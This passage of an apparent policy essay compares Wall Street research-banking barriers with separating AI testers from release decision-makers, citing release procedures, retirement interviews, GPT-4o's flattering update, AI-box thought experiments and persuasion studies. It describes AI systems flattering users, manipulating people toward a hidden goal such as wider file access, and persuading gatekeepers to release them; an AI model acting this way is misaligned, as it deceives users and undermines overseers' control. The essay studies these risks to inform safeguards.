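In the Wall Street Journal, Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the end of the settlement, particularly the loss of mandatory chaperones. Cook replied that the settlement had always covered only a few firms, whereas FINRA's rules also apply to more than 250 others. He pointed out that the settlement had not prevented the Toys "R" Us conduct at the banks it bound, and that FINRA had punished that conduct under its own rules.

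Cook is right that the settlement failed to prevent that episode, but so did FINRA's rules, which also applied to all ten banks. His argument is also weakened because Corwin and colleagues found that the earlier industry-wide rules had done little at the large banks outside the settlement, and FINRA said in 2015 that its new rule kept the core provisions of those rules. The data from Corwin and colleagues end in 2009, though, so they can't show whether the 2015 additions made the rules more effective. Cook also has a stake because he runs FINRA, whose rules have replaced the settlement.

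FINRA may loosen the rules further. Its agenda for October 2026 includes a plan to streamline its research rules "consistent with applicable statutes". It held a roundtable in January, but was still gathering views and had not yet made a proposal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the separation of research from banking, so FINRA can't abolish it unless Congress changes the law.

### When analysts know what their employer wants

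A barrier that keeps a trader from learning of Alder's bid can't keep analysts from knowing their employer's interests. The 2003 settlement required the first page of every research report to state that the bank "does and seeks to do business with" the companies it covers. This disclosure warned investors about the conflict but also reminded analysts of it every time they published.

Rules against influence therefore have to protect people who already know which answer their employer would prefer. Limits on pay, evaluation and retaliation do this by reducing the harm an analyst can suffer for giving the unwelcome answer. They can't remove every pressure. An analyst may want to stay on good terms with a company's managers because she needs them to return her calls. The bank managers who set the research budget may exclude bankers from the decision, but they know how much money the bankers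 bring in. If they promote analysts whose opinions cause the least trouble, ambitious analysts will have a reason to avoid causing trouble.

This kind of influence also leaves less evidence than a leak. If an analyst decides on her own to soften a Sell into a Hold, there may be no message or meeting to find, and she may believe she was just being cautious. Spitzer's evidence was unusual because Merrill's analysts had written down what they really thought. After 2002, any analyst who had followed the case knew not to do this.

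Corwin and colleagues could still detect the bias because analysts at other banks had rated the same companies. An AI company that wanted to know whether the people deciding on a release were biased towards it would need a similar comparison, made by people who had seen the same test results but had no stake in the decision. The 2003 settlement gave investors a comparison of this kind by making the banks pay for independent research, but only for five years.

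## Who talks with an AI system and who decides about it today

Regulators have barred bankers from influencing research analysts, but no such rule separates the people who talk with an AI system from the people who decide what happens to it. No leading developer appears to have adopted one voluntarily. Some people belong to both groups, and the rest work closely together.

### Testers, engineers and executives

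A developer's own testers talk with a model before release to find out, for example, whether it could help with a cyberattack. Outside evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, run their own tests. Once the company starts using the model internally, engineers and researchers give it work and discuss the results with it throughout the day.

These internal users are probably the largest group of staff who talk with the model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research and engineering there at any one time. By November Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Staff read very little of what the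 agents do. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Engineers therefore probably base their opinions of the model mostly on their own dealings with it.

Far fewer people make decisions about an AI system than talk with it. Pistillo and colleagues attribute the important decisions to senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists, Responsible Scaling Officers, and safety and security committees. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive responsible for the policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the version in force in 2025, staff tested a new model and reported the results, and the officer and the chief executive decided whether the company could release it.

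OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes a similar sequence. A group of senior safety staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision.

These procedures send test results upwards, but they don't limit who may talk to whom. A tester can tell the chief executive over lunch that a model is trustworthy, and the chief executive can talk to the model and form his own view. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, was also its chief science officer, a job that almost certainly required him to use the models.

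AI agents also help prepare what the people who make decisions read. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents already summarise, filter and analyse evaluation findings. Even if a company kept every tester away from the chief executive, the summary the chief executive reads might come from a model closely related to the one under review.

Outside evaluators come closest to being separate from the people who decide, because they have no vote. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can look and warn but can't stop anything. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. The evaluators should learn more that way, but they will also get to know the staff, and many of the insider tips that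 investigators traced passed between people who knew each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether evaluators who work inside a company's building are independent of it.

### Interviews before retirement

In November 2025 Anthropic published a commitment to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences about later models. A trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced requests for a standard interview procedure and for more support for users attached to a retiring model.

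Anthropic did not promise to act on such preferences, but it soon acted on one. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The model's interview answers had included an interest in continuing to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

The interviews deliberately pass information from the people who talk with a model to the people who decide about it, and the commitments do not keep the interviewers away from those who decide on retirement. The procedure does leave a written record, as a wall-crossing does in a bank, so someone could later compare the model's answers with what the company did. A newsletter costs the company little, and the procedure would matter more if a model argued in its answers against being retired.

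### The return of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May it wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had released the update because formal tests looked good and users in a trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. A barrier that let only measurements through would have blocked the testers' warning, which turned out to be right.

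On 7 August OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Users protested on social media and, the next day, in a public question-and-answer session with Altman. Some had lost a tool they relied on for work, while others wrote about GPT-4o as a friend. Altman quickly agreed to let paying subscribers use it again. A few days later he wrote that some people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that withdrawing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

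The chief executive had heard about users' attachment to a model, and this helped change a decision about whether it stayed in use. No information barrier separated him from these users, and an internal one would have made no difference because they were customers who could write to him in public.

Some users wanted GPT-4o back for reasons other than attachment, since GPT-5 had technical trouble on its first day that made it seem less capable. Many of those who complained were paying subscribers, so Altman had a business reason to keep them whether or not he shared their feelings. There is also no good evidence that GPT-4o steered its users towards demanding its return. Its agreeable manner may have been enough to make them want it back.

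OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By its count, only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day.

### Proposals to split the two roles

Researchers worried about persuasive AI systems well before ChatGPT. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong calls social engineering, or manipulating people, the most dangerous tool such a system would have. He cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in conversations with volunteers. The volunteers would earn $10 for keeping him confined, but he persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts.

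In those games, the person who talked with the supposed AI could also release it. Armstrong, too, writes of picking the least corruptible gatekeeper. His other precautions mainly concern the system itself. Its keepers could limit it to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined", reset it after each run, and check a random sample of its answers. He also warns that a society might depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody would dare turn it off. The protests over GPT-4o were a mild version of that problem.

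The earliest clear proposal to separate talking with an AI from deciding on its release seems to be *On the Boxing of AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An Observer talks with the AI, a Gatekeeper controls its release, and the Observer doesn't know who the Gatekeeper is. If the AI wins the Observer over, he can't let it out and doesn't know whom to ask. Others may have had the idea first, since Yampolskiy (2011) had already proposed a protocol for confining an AI in *Leakproofing the singularity*. Another post, *The AI Box Box*, also proposes that the person talking with the AI be unable to release it, and that his long-term memory be impaired so that he can't remember the AI's suggestions and act on them.

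These are thought experiments, and the first depends on a condition that a company would struggle to meet. Everyone at Anthropic or OpenAI knows who the chief executive is, so a tester persuaded by the model would know whom to approach. The posts also deal with a single decision, whether to let a confined system out, but developers now use their models inside the company, often before the public can, and make decisions about them repeatedly.

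### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that AI systems could weaken human control by persuading the people who oversee them, and that researchers have not yet studied this danger systematically. Much of the existing evidence comes from politics.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical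 conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours of paid time preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The charity canvassers had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers.

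| Human persuaders | Shift in ratings beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI systems in the second experiment. On a comparable basis, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. Their own improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

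The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making false ones. Limiting how much a system writes, as Armstrong suggested, might therefore help, although the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

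The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. After talking with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of the effect on political attitudes later faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. The surveys don't show how quickly the effects faded. A decision about a model might come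 the day after a persuasive conversation, when the effect could still be close to its peak.

### From survey participants to trained overseers

These results are hard to apply to people whose job is to oversee AI systems. The participants were volunteers from an online survey panel, talking to a stranger about proposals that many of them had no special reason to follow. A tester knows the system may mislead her. She can check its claims against test results, ask colleagues, and may have training in how such systems manipulate people. Any of this could make her harder to persuade.

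In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the proposal and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But these figures measure the AI's advantage over humans, not its whole effect, and knowing about a policy is different from knowing how to question an AI.

Other differences could make a tester easier to persuade. She may talk with the same system every working day for months and rely on it for her own work. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

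*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions somewhat closer to those an overseer makes. Its 120 participants, also recruited online, discussed four choices with an AI, such as which candidate to hire and which files a coding agent could open. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal. In the file task, for example, it sought access to the participant's whole home directory. When the AI had a hidden goal, participants made the decision that served it 65.4% of the time. Some would presumably have made the same choice anyway, so the AI changed a smaller share of decisions than this.

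When a second, weaker AI model read the conversation and privately warned the participant of apparent manipulation, the rate fell to 30.4%. But the warnings also made participants 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice with an honest AI. Such a system would protect the person talking with the AI, whereas a barrier protects the people who decide about it after the AI has won that person over.

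In each of these experiments, the AI tried to persuade the person it was talking with. None measured whether that person then persuaded a colleague who had never talked with the AI, which is the step a barrier is supposed to block. If the AI's advantage comes from making many claims quickly, someone who repeats its case from memory should lose much of that advantage. But the person deciding would hear the case from a colleague she trusts, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective.

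### How the number of people affects the risk

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company has 20 people who talk with an AI system and 5 who decide about it, and lets only written test results pass between the two groups. There are 100 ways to pair someone from the first group with someone from the second. If each pair has a 0.1% chance every month of a private talk in which the first person's opinion of the system changes how the second sees it, the company should expect about one such talk every ten months.

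Any one pair has only about a 1.2% chance of a consequential talk over a year. But 100 pairs over 12 months make 1,200 opportunities, and the chance that none of them leads to such a talk is 0.999^1,200, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one is about 70%. With 4 people who talk with the system and 3 who decide about it, there are 12 pairs and 144 opportunities, and the chance of at least one falls to about 13%.

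This calculation assumes that each pair behaves independently of the others, which isn't true in real offices. Suppose that everyone follows the rules perfectly in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth, perhaps because the company is rushing to release a model, each pair's monthly chance of a consequential talk rises to 1%. The average chance per pair is still 0.1% a month, but the larger group now has about a 10% chance of such a talk in a given year, and the smaller group about 8%. Shrinking the group helps much less when the same pressure affects everyone at once.

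The calculation also assumes that people in a small group are no closer to each other than people in a large one. If the 4 people who talk with the system share a corridor with the 3 who decide about it, and each pair has a 1% chance of a leak every month, the chance of at least one leak over a year is about 76%, higher than for the group of 25.
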